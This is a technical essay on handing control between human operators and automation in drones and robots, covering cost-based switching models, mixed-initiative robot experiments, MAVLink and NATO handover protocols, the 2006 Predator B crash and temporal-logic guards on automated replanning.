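With p = 0.4, the limits are 5 and about 3.3, so no value of d satisfies both conditions for an override. At d = 3.8, the thresholds correctly select staying, which has a loss of 3.8, compared with 4 for an agreed handover and 4.28 for an override. The limit a/(1 − p) applies only to the override. A programmer who also applied it to staying would wrongly order a handover at d = 3.8.

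The thresholds fail at slightly larger differences. At a difference of 4.5, staying costs 4.5, an override costs 4.7 and an agreed handover costs only 4, but the thresholds leave the automation in control because 4.5 is below 5. The cause is a gap in the proof. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives the proof in full, and it compares staying with an override, and an override with an agreed handover, but never staying with an agreed handover. Making the missing comparison adds the condition that the automation should keep control only if d is also below h + a, which is 4 in this example.

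The error occurs only if p is below h/(h + a), which is 0.5 here, and it grows as p falls. At p = 0.1, the thresholds would keep the automation in control up to a difference of 20, although an agreed handover never costs more than 4. The error is therefore largest when the human can't rely on an override and most needs the automation's cooperation. Software can avoid it by computing the costs in the table and choosing the option with the lowest cost.

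Banik and Hovakimyan also show that an override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a). If taking over costs the human much more than a handover costs the automation, an override has to be very reliable to be worth attempting.

The model also makes it less likely that control passes back and forth. While the human is in control, keeping it has a cost of Vᴴ and an agreed handback has a cost of Vᴬ + h + a. With the switching costs from the example, the human hands back control only when Vᴬ is at least 4 lower than Vᴴ. With p = 0.8, the human takes over only when Vᴬ is at least 2.5 higher than Vᴴ. Between these limits, whoever has control keeps it.

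### What the override probability measures

The two 2026 papers use the same equations but define p differently. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which depends on delays, the interface and how the system settles competing commands. *Principled Authority Switching* defines it as the chance that the human uses the authority to override at all, which can depend on trust, workload and the urgency of the task. An earlier version, *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), calls p the probability of human intent and suggests that it would equal 1 if both sides had the same goals.

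The cost table fits the first definition best, because the probability applies only after the human has decided to act and has incurred h. But the proposed method for estimating p during operation fits the second. Banik and Hovakimyan take the occasions when the automation was in control and did not request a handover, and calculate the share in which the human overrode it. An operator who overrode it on two of twenty such occasions would get an estimate of 0.1, even if the switch worked both times and the other eighteen gave no reason to intervene. Using that estimate in the thresholds would mean assuming that a perfectly reliable switch fails nine times out of ten.

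On a real vehicle, takeovers can also fail for reasons that a fixed probability does not capture. When a PX4 multicopter pauses before a failsafe, moving the stick does not trigger a takeover at any point during the delay. In the model, a human whose attempts succeed with probability p = 0.4 has about a 22 per cent chance of failing three times in a row, but a pilot who pushes the stick three times during PX4's delay fails every time, and then succeeds at once with the mode switch. Information about which command works in the current state would be more useful to a planner than an average success rate.

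Measuring how readily people intervene requires giving everyone the same problem. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant supervises one simulated tracked robot as it explores a tunnel, and steps in when the robot gets into difficulty. The robot's actions are prerecorded, so all participants see the same run until they intervene, and differences in timing come from the operators. The study examines whether experts step in closer to the moment of failure, and whether operators, particularly novices, prefer a robot that asks for help. Such data could show whether one value of p can serve for different operators.

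### The simulated quadrotor and the lane-keeping test

Banik and Hovakimyan test their rule on a simulated four-rotor drone that moves only up and down. It starts above a target altitude and has 30 steps of 0.1 seconds to descend. A second computer controller stands in for the human, correcting errors faster than the automation but at a higher cost. The switching costs are 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the automation, each multiplied by the square of the drone's distance from its target state. To imitate changing attention, they set p to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 for the last eight steps.

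They compare their rule with three alternatives over 1,000 runs from random starting states. Two of the alternatives never switch. The third gives control to the human whenever the tracking error exceeds 1 and returns it when the error falls below 1.

| Strategy | Total cost | Average handovers | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
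| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Cost-based rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The cost under the cost-based rule is 6 per cent lower than under human control and 11 per cent lower than under automated control. In their conclusion, however, Banik and Hovakimyan claim reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which their results contradict. They also give the time under human control as 59 per cent in the text. They blame the poor result of the error threshold partly on unnecessary handovers, but that strategy made only about half as many handovers as theirs, so the number of handovers can't explain its cost, though bad timing might.

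The reported behaviour also conflicts with the theory. With these switching costs, an override can be the best choice only if p is at least 0.6. Early in the descent p is 0.3, yet Banik and Hovakimyan report that the human's best policy at that stage is to keep attempting an override whenever the automation is in control. According to the cost table, either staying or an agreed handover would have a lower cost.

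Even without these problems, a rule that minimises a cost should do better than fixed strategies when they are compared on that same cost. The size of the reduction is more informative than the ranking, and here it is modest. The descent lasts three seconds, during which control changes hands almost twice on average. The drivers who needed up to 15 seconds to resume control could not have kept up with these handovers.

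Banik and Hovakimyan also simulate a car that has to stay in the centre of its lane at 15 metres per second. They measure performance by an upper bound on the cost from any starting position of a given size. The bound is 270.19 for automation alone, 222.54 for the human controller alone and 230.20 for a switch every ten steps. With the cost-based rule, it is 219.79 if the automation starts in control and 219.54 if the human does. That is almost 19 per cent better than automation alone but only about 1 per cent better than leaving the human in control throughout. Given the switching costs, an override is worthwhile only if p is at least two thirds. Here p is 0.6, so the test doesn't cover conditions in which the human should take over without the automation's agreement.

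A separate sweep with simpler dynamics does reach them. The minimum there is 0.636, but overrides become worthwhile only at about 0.68. At p = 0.9, an override is the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

### Predicting the need for a handover

People can take over more safely if they know in advance that they will have to. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system that looks ahead for situations the automation can't handle. Its example is an automated car, but the idea applies to any vehicle with a planner.

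The planner uses a simplified model of the world, with features such as the car's position and speed and actions such as accelerating or changing lanes. It simulates where the automation's current decisions would lead. A second component checks each sequence of predicted states against a formal description of dangerous road situations. This description is written in description logic, a language for stating facts and constraints that software can reason with. The component then returns a level of danger based on the number and severity of the dangerous situations it finds.

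If the predicted route is too dangerous, the planner first looks for another one, which can make the handover unnecessary. If there is no good alternative, the system asks the driver at an early point A to take over, instead of sounding an alarm at the later point B, where the driver has to act. A language generator turns the logical description of the danger into a short explanation. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may take over.

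A planner can give advance notice only of events that its model covers. It can predict a construction zone if its map includes one, but it would not have predicted the sunlight that disturbed the drone's altitude readings over the river unless someone had described reflections as a danger. The driver therefore still needs the late alarm for events the planner misses.

Wiehr and colleagues linked their framework to AirSim, an open-source simulator, but their 2020 paper contains only a plan for a user study. The study would have compared a beep alone at point B with a beep preceded by an early request, one followed by an explanation, and one with both. Participants would have driven towards a construction zone while doing a second task and encountered hazards such as a truck carrying an unsecured load.

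The group followed up part of the idea in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated handovers with advance notice and explanations in highly automated driving. The abstract still describes the use of planning and description logic as a concept and limits the study to part of it. The evaluation therefore does not show that the complete chain, from prediction to warning to safe takeover, works.

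### Experiments in which either side could take control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested what happens when both the operator and the automation may take control. Their wheeled robot had two modes. In one, the operator drove it with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicked a location on a map and the robot drove there by itself. Both the operator, using a button, and a program called the control switcher could change modes.

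The switcher judged whoever was driving by the robot's progress. A planner with an ideal map, free of unexpected obstacles, calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The switcher subtracted the robot's actual speed to get an error e, and smoothed it so that brief stops would not count:

Eₜ = 0.06eₜ + 0.94Eₜ₋₁

An early version changed modes whenever the smoothed error E exceeded 0.07 metres per second. The error could not exceed 0.1, so a robot that had been on schedule and then stopped would trigger a change after 20 updates. Chiou and colleagues chose the numbers by replaying earlier drives and matching the moments when operators had changed modes. In a pilot test, this version still switched far too often. Its replacement used fuzzy logic, which sorts values into overlapping categories instead of applying one sharp limit. It changed modes only if the error was large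 and the robot was not reversing, because a reversing robot might be backing out of a tight spot.

The first experiment used a simulated robot and 16 participants. They drove the robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise disturbed the robot's sensors, and in another, participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving. The trip took an average of 418.5 seconds when only the operator could change modes, 392.3 seconds when only the switcher could and 374.2 seconds when both could. Participants also reported a lower workload with the switcher. Their average score on a standard questionnaire was 43.6 when only the operator could change modes, 28.9 with the switcher alone and 33.2 with both.

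Practice may account for much of the gain. The same people had completed the operator-only trials seven months earlier, so they already knew the arena when they used the switcher. When both sides could change modes, the switcher made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes per trip, and for four participants it made none. The comparison between the two versions with a switcher is more reliable, because Chiou and colleagues varied their order. Letting the operator change modes as well saved 18 seconds but slightly increased workload.

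*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a more recent study, avoids this kind of practice effect by giving each person only one condition. Its 30 participants, in three groups of ten, control robot arms with both hands. Control can shift to an assistance program, and the handles signal by touch when the program intervenes. Control returns to the operator when the assistance ends. With only ten people in each group, differences between individuals can easily hide a real effect or be mistaken for one.

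Chiou and colleagues' second experiment used a real robot in a university building. The 12 participants searched offices for stuffed animals that stood for victims and signs that marked hazards, then drew what they had found on a floor plan. The order of the conditions varied this time. The search took 366.3 seconds with the joypad alone, 327.9 seconds when the operator could change modes and 349.5 seconds when the switcher could as well. The operator-only version was clearly faster than the joypad. The version in which both could change modes did not differ significantly from either of the others, so this experiment did not reproduce the advantage seen in the simulation.

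Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly through a gap narrowed by a box. The switcher registered poor progress towards the original goal and gave control to the automation. The operators had not finished, so they took it back. Mode changes rose from 9.1 per trip without the switcher to 15.1 with it, and the switcher made 3.4 of those 15.1. Many participants said they generally trusted the switcher but felt restricted and sometimes found it intrusive.

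Trips with more mode changes by the switcher also took longer, perhaps because the conflict wasted time. But slow drivers would also have triggered the switcher more often, and Chiou and colleagues acknowledge both explanations. A pause of a couple of seconds after each mode change did not prevent the conflict, because the disagreement lasted longer than the pause.

A switching cost like the one in Banik and Hovakimyan's model would not have solved the problem either. It makes handovers rarer when both sides want the same result, but here the operator wanted to read a sign while the switcher was still measuring progress towards the middle of the room. Banik and Hovakimyan begin to address this difference in *Flip Co-op* with a version of the model that gives the human and the automation separate costs.

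Chiou and colleagues observe that the operator and the switcher could override each other aggressively even when they were wrong. They suggest making the switcher better at recognising what the operator is trying to do, and replacing sudden changes with a negotiation. The operator could refuse to give up control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the switcher could insist on a change in a critical situation. The switcher could also give the reason for a proposed mode change.

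In the state machine, the switcher therefore sends a request and waits before it takes control. If silence counts as consent and a refusal blocks the change, the switcher can take over when an operator is busy drawing on the floor plan and doesn't answer, instead of leaving the robot standing still until someone drives it. An operator who is reading a hazard sign can press a button to refuse and keep control. The drawbacks are an extra button press for the operator and a few more seconds of waiting for the idle robot. A ground robot can tolerate that wait more easily than an aircraft close to an obstacle.

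## Handover between control stations

The robot experiments involved one operator and one control switcher, but many unmanned vehicles can receive commands from several control stations. To keep a drone in sight along a valley, a team might put a station at each end and pass the drone from one to the other halfway. Unless someone restricts the drone to a single station, it may accept commands from both.

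The control record could correctly show "human" throughout a handover, so the planner also needs to check which station has control. Suppose the pilot at the west station has just passed the drone to the east station, and the planner needs approval for a detour. If it sends the request to the west station, someone who is no longer flying the drone may approve it without the current pilot hearing about the detour.

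Two stations may also control different functions at once, for example when one flies the drone and the other aims its camera. The record's entry for each function must therefore name the station that controls it.

### Requesting control through MAVLink

In December 2025, MAVLink's *Dialect*, a list of proposed additions to the format, set out the steps of a message exchange for handing over control between stations.

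Each station and vehicle has a number called a system ID. One component of the vehicle, usually the autopilot, acts as the system manager and determines which station controls the vehicle. The system manager broadcasts a control status message about once a second and whenever control changes. The message contains the ID of the controlling station, or zero if no station is in control, and a flag that shows whether another station may take over without permission.

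Suppose the east station is to take control from the west station. The east station finds the system manager by listening for the status message, then sends the manager a request command. If the takeover flag is set or no station is in control, the manager accepts the request and begins to broadcast the east station's ID. The vehicle's other components read this message and switch to following the east station's commands. They should reject commands from any other station, although another station may still request control.

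If the flag is not set, the manager rejects the request and notifies the west station, including the ID of the station that asked. The west station acknowledges the notice but keeps control for now. Its operator can then respond in three ways:

- The operator can do nothing. After a timeout of between 3 and 60 seconds, which both stations can display as a countdown, the request counts as rejected.
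- The operator can release control. The vehicle then has no controlling station until one requests it.
- The operator can request control again with the takeover flag set. The west station keeps control, but the east station has 10 seconds to repeat its request and take over. After that, the west station withdraws its permission.

Setting the flag is safer for a moving aircraft than releasing control, because the west station stays in control until the east station takes over. But neither option reserves the aircraft for the east station. The flag lets any station take over, so a third station that sent a request within those 10 seconds would get control. Under MAVLink's guidance, the pilots at both stations should coordinate a safe handover outside the protocol.

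A station can also request control of a single component, such as a camera, if the component supports this. The component then broadcasts its own status message, and control of it returns to the vehicle's main controller when no station controls it directly. A planner could use these messages to see who controls each component. The messages would not help when a pilot aims a fixed camera with the yaw stick, because the autopilot handles both the heading and the path.

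### Where the exchange can fail

MAVLink's system manager changes the control record as soon as it accepts a request, without waiting for the handover to finish. If the joystick at the station taking over is unplugged, the vehicle will obey that station and reject commands from the previous one, even though only the previous station can steer it by hand.

If the west station is in control and its computer crashes while the takeover flag is off, the manager rejects the east station's request and notifies the west station, which cannot reply. A missing reply counts as a refusal, so the east station stays locked out. The December 2025 description contains no rule that ends control by a station that has disappeared. The vehicle could set the controlling ID to zero after the station's heartbeats have been missing for some time. That timeout would have to be long enough to tolerate brief signal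 losses without locking out the east station for too long.

A zero in the status message shows that no control station holds the vehicle. A pilot with a hand-held radio could still be flying it, so a zero doesn't mean that the planner is free to act.

The exchange also does not restrict the planner. MAVLink lets a vehicle accept commands from its controlling station and from any component with the vehicle's own system ID. A planner on the companion computer would normally share that ID, so its commands would be accepted whichever station was in control. The exchange only determines which station is in control, so a conflict between a station and the automation needs a separate check.

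### Several controllers at once

The 2026 version of MAVLink's *Dialect* adds a mode in which several stations control one vehicle. One is the main station, and the status message can list up to ten secondary ones. All stations can send commands that change the vehicle's state, but only the main station can perform special operations such as manual control. A station can request the main role, and the autopilot software determines which stations are secondary.

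With eleven stations listed, all eleven count as being in control, so a planner can't identify a single controlling station. The main station matters most when someone is steering by hand. But if a secondary station is also allowed to change the mission, a planner that checks only the main station could replace a plan that the secondary station's operator has just sent.

Another proposed message reports where manual input is coming from. If the source is a MAVLink device, such as a joystick at a control station, the message identifies the device's system and component. It can also report mixed input, where a MAVLink device is only one of the sources. The message is meant for display at ground stations, but a planner could also read it to detect that the east station has the main role while someone in the field is using a hand-held radio.

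A third proposal divides manual control by function. Stations can already send a message that overrides the channels of a hand-held radio, each of which typically carries the input from one stick or switch. The proposed new version of that message covers 32 channels and marks which ones the sender wants to override. One station could therefore override the camera channels and leave the steering channels to another.

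In 2026, MAVLink still marked all of these proposals as work in progress and warned against using them in production. The warning is reasonable because the status message had already changed. The December 2025 version had a single field for the controlling station, which the later version replaced with the main station and the list of secondary ones. A planner written for the earlier message would depend on a field that no longer exists.

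The older exchange, with its optional password, is part of MAVLink's common message set, which vehicles and stations are expected to use. The exchange has no message to notify the controlling station that another station has requested control, and no flag to permit a takeover. Two operators can still arrange a transfer by radio or telephone, with one releasing control and the other requesting it, but no station controls the vehicle in between.

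The newer exchange handles this better but no longer uses a password. The vehicle reads the sender's ID from the message header, where a sender can enter any number, so the exchange needs message signing to keep out impostors. Each station also needs its own ID. If two stations share one, the vehicle cannot tell them apart, and control can move between them without any change in the status message.

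### NATO's levels of control

STANAG 4586, a NATO standard, is meant to let one country's control stations work with another's unmanned aircraft. It divides access to an aircraft into five levels. At level 1, a station receives the aircraft's sensor data indirectly, through another system. At level 2, it receives the data directly from the aircraft. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 covers control of the flight except launch and recovery, and level 5 also includes those.

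A station requests a level of control over an aircraft. A software module that translates between the standard and the aircraft's own commands returns the level granted. A crew at an airfield can therefore launch the aircraft, pass control to a station near the area of interest, and take it back for the landing.

This division would suit a planner, which could consult the station that controls the flight before changing the route, and the station that controls the payload before disrupting the payload's view. However, the levels are coarser than a record for each function. They also describe only what a station is allowed to do, so a station can hold level 4 while its operator is out of the room.

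### The Predator B crash near Nogales

An accident in Arizona shows that an aircraft can be in danger even when the record of who is in control is correct. On 25 April 2006, at about 03:50, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed in a remote area near Nogales after eight hours in the air. The crash substantially damaged the aircraft but injured nobody on the ground, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

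The control station had two almost identical consoles. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, while a payload operator used the other to control the onboard sensor. Both consoles had the same aircraft controls, including one that could stop the engine.

The crew had to delay take-off because they could not establish a link between the first console and the aircraft, according to the accident report quoted in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. During the flight that console locked up, and the pilot switched control to the second one.

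The pilot didn't follow the checklist for switching consoles. The engine control on the second console was in the fuel cutoff position, so the engine lost all power once that console took over. A payload operator doesn't need to keep the engine control where a pilot would, so this kind of mismatch is easy to overlook.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the missed checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station as the probable cause. Customs and Border Protection had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. According to the NTSB's accident record, the pilot had 3,571 flight hours, but only 27 in this type of aircraft. The investigators also cited repeated, unresolved console lockups and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures.

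The same pilot was in control before and after the switch. Records of the pilot's name and the console in use would have stayed accurate, but they would not have kept the engine running. The handover lacked a check that the receiving console's settings matched those the aircraft was using.

A checklist relies on a person to make this comparison while also dealing with a frozen console. Software on the aircraft could instead compare the new console's throttle, fuel and mode settings with its own before completing the handover, and flag any mismatch. It should still accept the new console if the settings differ, because the first console had locked up and a refusal would have left nobody able to fly the aircraft. But it should keep the current engine setting until the pilot moves the control to match it. The pilot would then need a separate command to shut down the engine deliberately.

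The drone that climbed to 734 feet had a similar problem. Its throttle stick caused no trouble until a mode change made the aircraft respond to it.

MAVLink's proposed exchange would not have prevented the Nogales crash, because its messages do not include the positions of the controls. If both consoles had used the same system ID, the status message would not have changed. The proposed report on manual input could have distinguished the two consoles if each had its own component ID.

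Other settings must also match, and some MAVLink messages help with this. One message in the common set can report both the vehicle's actual mode and the mode its user last commanded. According to MAVLink, the two differ if a failsafe has taken over. An operator about to receive an aircraft that is flying home could therefore see whether the previous operator ordered the return.

The receiving station also needs the current plan. If the automation has replanned since the east station last downloaded the mission, the east operator may be looking at a route the drone is no longer following. MAVLink identifies the version in use with a checksum, a short number computed from the plan's contents. If the station computes the same number from its own copy, the two plans almost certainly match. A planner could require this match before it treats a handover as complete.

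### International rules

Several remote pilot stations may control an aircraft in turn during a long flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, works on the principle that only one station controls the aircraft at a time. MAVLink's multi-controller mode would fit this principle only if the secondary stations could not issue piloting commands.

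ICAO has divided the subject between annexes to its founding convention. Volume VI of Annex 10 covers the command and control link between the station and the aircraft. According to ICAO, its Council adopted the volume on 1 March 2021, to become effective on 12 July 2021 and applicable on 26 November 2026. Part IV of Annex 6 covers the operation of remotely piloted aircraft, and ICAO announced that operators will need a certificate similar to an airline's. Part IV became effective in July 2024 and, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO issues annex on safe and standardised RPAS operations*, also becomes applicable on 26 November 2026.

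Sources disagree about that date. Diotalevi, who represented the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations on ICAO's expert panel, reported that ICAO had decided to postpone the standards to November 2028. He attributed the delay to unclear procedures for the control link and for avoiding other aircraft, and said that only partial information was available. His report covers meetings up to March 2024, while Unmanned Airspace describes the operating rules as already effective, which suggests that its account is more recent. The postponement may also have applied to only some of the standards. The 2026 date has better support, but an operator planning international flights would need to confirm it with the national aviation authority.

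These annexes cover international operations. A team that passes control of a small drone from station to station along a valley has to follow national rules instead, and so do the operators of most of the drones described so far.

### A model of a transfer between stations

Even a simple transfer can go wrong through many sequences of events, because messages can arrive late or not at all. In *Formal Analysis of an Authority Transfer Protocol for UAVs*, Rodrigues (2024) examined a protocol that transfers control of a drone between ground stations with a common range, on flights beyond the operator's sight. Rodrigues used model checking, which automatically searches a model's reachable states for violations of stated properties.

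Rodrigues's master's thesis, written in Porto, divides the operation into start-up, mission and handover. He derived requirements for the drone, covering start-up, telemetry and message handling, and separate ones for ground control, covering start-up, messages and commands. He then built the model in NuSMV, an established model checker, and revised it twice.

In the first version, the drone and the ground station each had their own module and properties, and a main module connected them. For the second and third versions, Rodrigues derived further requirements and stated the properties for the model as a whole. The code shrank from about twenty pages to about six.

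Properties of the whole model suit this problem because the worst failures involve more than one machine. For example, the west station may release the drone, but the east station may never receive the message that grants it control. Each station is then in a legal state, but no one is flying the drone. Only a property that refers to both stations and the drone can rule this out.

Rodrigues wrote the properties in two formal languages. Linear temporal logic describes what must be true along every possible run of the system, for example that each request for control eventually gets an answer. Computation tree logic can also express that something remains possible, for example that a station could still regain control from every reachable state. A protocol could satisfy the first example by refusing every request, so a designer would want to check both properties.

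Rodrigues calls the work an initial analysis and presents the requirements as a foundation for later versions, including strategies for a lost connection. The thesis is therefore better evidence that model checking can help engineers refine a handover protocol than that this protocol is ready for use in flight. Any such result also depends on what the model includes. If a model of the Nogales handover contained only the messages and the identity of the controlling console, a model checker would find no fault, because control reached the console the pilot had chosen. The model would also have to include the position of the engine control for the checker to find the fault.

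## The check before a new plan takes effect

Handover rules determine who controls a vehicle, but they don't stop its planner from acting at the wrong moment. That requires a guard, a condition that must be true before a given step can happen. The vehicle's designers have to decide which step to guard.

An automated change of plan has four steps. Suppose the wind picks up while a drone is flying a search pattern. The software detects that the battery won't last for the whole pattern and that the drone needs a new plan. The planner computes a shorter pattern, then proposes it by sending it to the flight controller or showing it to the operator. Finally, the drone commits the plan, meaning it starts to follow it. The MAPE-K loop has phases for analysis, planning and execution but none for a proposal. If a design leaves the proposal out, a finished plan takes effect before it can be rejected.

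### Why the guard belongs on the commit

Only the commit changes where the vehicle goes. If a guard stopped the software from detecting problems during manual flight, the pilot would get no warning about the battery. If it stopped the planner from computing, no plan would be ready at handback, when the operator returns control. Computing a plan while the operator flies uses some processing power but doesn't move the vehicle, and the plan may be useful. Some planners, however, have to move something to gather data, for example by turning the camera. That movement is a commit for the camera and needs its own check.

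In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) distinguishes software that only logs or reports a violation from enforcement software, which prevents it. He recommends pairing a machine-learning component with a governor that keeps wrong output from reaching the rest of the system. A guard that runs before a new plan takes effect works the same way. It doesn't depend on how the planner reaches its results, so engineers can replace the planner and keep the guard.

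The check only works if every automated change of plan passes through it. The flight controller's failsafes are easy to forget, but one of them caused the low-battery crash. Some emergencies may justify an exception for these failsafes, but any exception should be a rule that someone wrote on purpose, not an accidental way around the check.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a related design, a shield that enforces stated properties on the commands sent to a drone's autopilot. Its example treats the human operator and a low-level planner as a single source of commands. The shield is partly meant to protect against operators overlooking a safety property because they are tired, busy or unsure how the planner will carry out an order. It can keep a drone out of a forbidden area regardless of who sent the command. To enforce rules about who is in control, it would also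 need to identify which of the two sent each command, because a waypoint that is acceptable from the operator may be wrong from the planner.

### Always, eventually, until and since

Engineers can state what the guard must achieve in linear temporal logic, the language in which Rodrigues described a transfer between stations. *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, 2014) applies it to drone missions. "Always", written □, means that something is true now and at every later step. For example, if p means "the drone is in a restricted zone" and ¬ means "not", □¬p requires the drone to stay out of the zone for the whole flight. "Eventually", written ♦, means that something is true now or at some later step, and can be used to require that a drone reach a waypoint. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q happens now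 or later and p stays true until then.

Some authors write G for "always" and F for "eventually", as *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) does.

A guard also has to check earlier steps. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh et al., 2020) uses past-time operators, including "since", written S. The formula p S q means that q was true at some step and p has been true at every step after it.

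### Four requirements

The following requirements use these operators. They are derived from the cases described so far and are not a published standard, though published software and specifications contain parts of them.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | The vehicle commits a plan only while the automation is in control. | □(commitₚ → auto) |
| 2. Freshness | The vehicle commits a plan only if no handover has occurred since the planner began to compute it. | □(commitₚ → (¬handover S startₚ)) |
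| 3. Suspension | A takeover suspends the plan in force. | □(takeover → (¬steering W commit)) |
| 4. Progress | If the automation keeps control and the vehicle needs a new plan, it eventually commits one. | □((need ∧ □auto) → ♦commit) |

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". *Auto* is true while the automation is in control, *startₚ* when the planner begins to compute plan p, and *commitₚ* when plan p takes effect. *Commit* without the subscript is true when any plan takes effect. *Handover* and *takeover* are each true at the step when that transfer of control completes. *Steering* is true while a plan steers the vehicle, and *need* while the vehicle needs a new plan. W works like "until" but doesn't require the later event to happen, because an operator who takes over may land by hand and never return control.

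The control and freshness requirements each block plans that the other lets through. For example, if the planner starts computing a plan while the operator is flying and finishes before any handover, the plan is fresh, and only the control requirement keeps it from taking effect.

Suppose the automation is flying the drone at 15 metres per second and the planner needs 10 seconds to compute a new route. Two seconds in, the operator takes over to avoid a crane, then hands control back six seconds later. The automation is in control again when the plan is ready, so the control requirement is met. Only the freshness requirement prevents the commit, because the route doesn't account for the detour, which may have taken the drone up to 90 metres from the position used in the plan.

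The requirement must refer to the computation of plan p specifically. If it required only that some computation had begun since the last handover, the planner could make the old plan acceptable by starting a new computation after the handback. If a computation starts in the same step as a handover, "since" does not count that handover, because it covers only the steps afterwards. Mavridou and colleagues define an inclusive version that also covers the starting step. It is safer here because the planner may have read the vehicle's position just before control changed.

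The freshness check covers only one way a plan can become stale. An obstacle can move or a road can close while the automation stays in control, and the planner needs separate checks for those changes.

The suspension requirement covers the opposite order, in which the vehicle commits a plan just before the operator takes over. The commit was legitimate, but the plan must stop steering the vehicle once the operator has control. Under the formula, the plan stays suspended after the operator hands back control, until the vehicle commits a plan again. Between the handback and that commit, the vehicle needs a holding action, such as hovering for a multicopter or circling for a fixed-wing aircraft.

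### A vehicle that never replans

A planner that never commits a new plan satisfies the first three requirements. The control and freshness requirements restrict only commits, and this planner makes none. The suspension requirement affects only the plan the vehicle took off with. A drone with this planner would pass a check of all three requirements, yet follow its original search pattern until the battery ran out. The check would also pass a broken guard that always reads "human in control" and rejects every plan.

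The progress requirement rules both out. It stops applying if the operator takes over, because the automation is then no longer in control. It applies again if the vehicle still needs a new plan after the operator hands control back.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a drone could satisfy the requirement by replanning a second before its battery fails. Signal temporal logic, an extension for measured signals, adds time limits. *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs with Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) uses ♦[0,8] for a task in which two drones each have to reach a goal within 8 seconds. A progress requirement with the same limit would be:

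□(need → ♦[0,8](commit ∨ ¬auto))

Within 8 seconds of needing a plan, either the vehicle commits one or the automation loses control (∨ means "or"). Without the time limit, this formula is equivalent to the one in the table.

Whether a planner can meet a deadline depends heavily on its algorithm. Humphrey and colleagues used a model checker to compute plans for four drones that had to reach one point together from different directions. On a five-by-five grid, with the most constraints on keeping the drones apart, one algorithm took 492 seconds and another took 0.277 seconds. Without those constraints, the first algorithm was faster. The tests date from 2014, so the ratio between the times is more informative than the times themselves. A planner that needs eight minutes would miss the deadline, and any handover during that time would make its plan stale and force it to start again.

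Sometimes no plan meets every goal. In that case, *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* allows the planner to relax task goals. A drone could then skip part of its search and still stay out of a no-fly zone. If the planner still finds no solution, the drone needs a fallback that counts as a plan, such as landing.

### A published rule about the pilot in control

Mavridou and colleagues examined ten benchmark problems that experts at Lockheed Martin wrote to represent aircraft software. In one of them, an autopilot commands a safety manoeuvre when a separate sensor detects a hazard. One requirement is that the autopilot must change from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. Another is that it must change from the transition state to its nominal state when the system is supported and the sensor data are good.

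A model checker found a conflict between two requirements that each seem reasonable by themselves. When the pilot is in control, the system is supported and the data are good, they require different states, so no autopilot can satisfy both. In this case the model went to standby, as the pilot requirement requires. Mavridou and colleagues changed the other requirement to apply only when the pilot is not in control, and the model checker then proved that it held.

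This is a small example of the control requirement, and it shows how easy that requirement is to leave out. The second rule accounts for sensors and support but not for the pilot. A planning rule such as "when the battery is low, commit a return route immediately" would have the same flaw. The progress requirement avoids this flaw because it applies only while the automation keeps control. The benchmark covers an autopilot's states, not plans that take time to compute, so it provides no evidence for the freshness requirement.

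A requirement in ordinary wording can also cover fewer cases than a reader expects. Mavridou and colleagues wrote the requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes its use in monitoring ICAROUS, NASA's software for unmanned aircraft. In the version Mavridou and colleagues used, a requirement of the form "if X, the autopilot shall immediately satisfy Y" applies only when X becomes true. In one of their examples, X stayed true for a second step, and FRET accepted a run in which Y was false at that step.

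The requirement "If the operator is in control, the planner shall immediately satisfy no commit" would forbid a commit only in the first instant of manual flight. "The planner shall always satisfy: operator in control implies no commit" would forbid one throughout manual flight, as intended. FRET includes a simulator that shows which sequences of events a formula accepts, and Mavridou and colleagues used it to find their own mistake.

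### The gap between the check and the commit

Even a correct formula can fail in software, because a program takes time to act on what it reads. Suppose the planner reads "automation in control" at 0 milliseconds, the operator takes over at 20 milliseconds, and the new plan takes effect at 40 milliseconds. The check was correct when the planner made it, but the vehicle still changes its plan while the operator is in control.

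At 15 metres per second, the vehicle covers only 60 centimetres in those 40 milliseconds. The bigger problem is that the vehicle then follows the new plan and keeps steering against the operator until someone stops the plan.

The gap is much larger if the planner reads a copy of the control status. If the flight controller sends its mode in a heartbeat once a second, the planner's copy can be a second old, even without transmission delays. The vehicle covers 15 metres in that time. Refreshing the copy ten times a second would reduce the distance to 1.5 metres but would not eliminate the gap.

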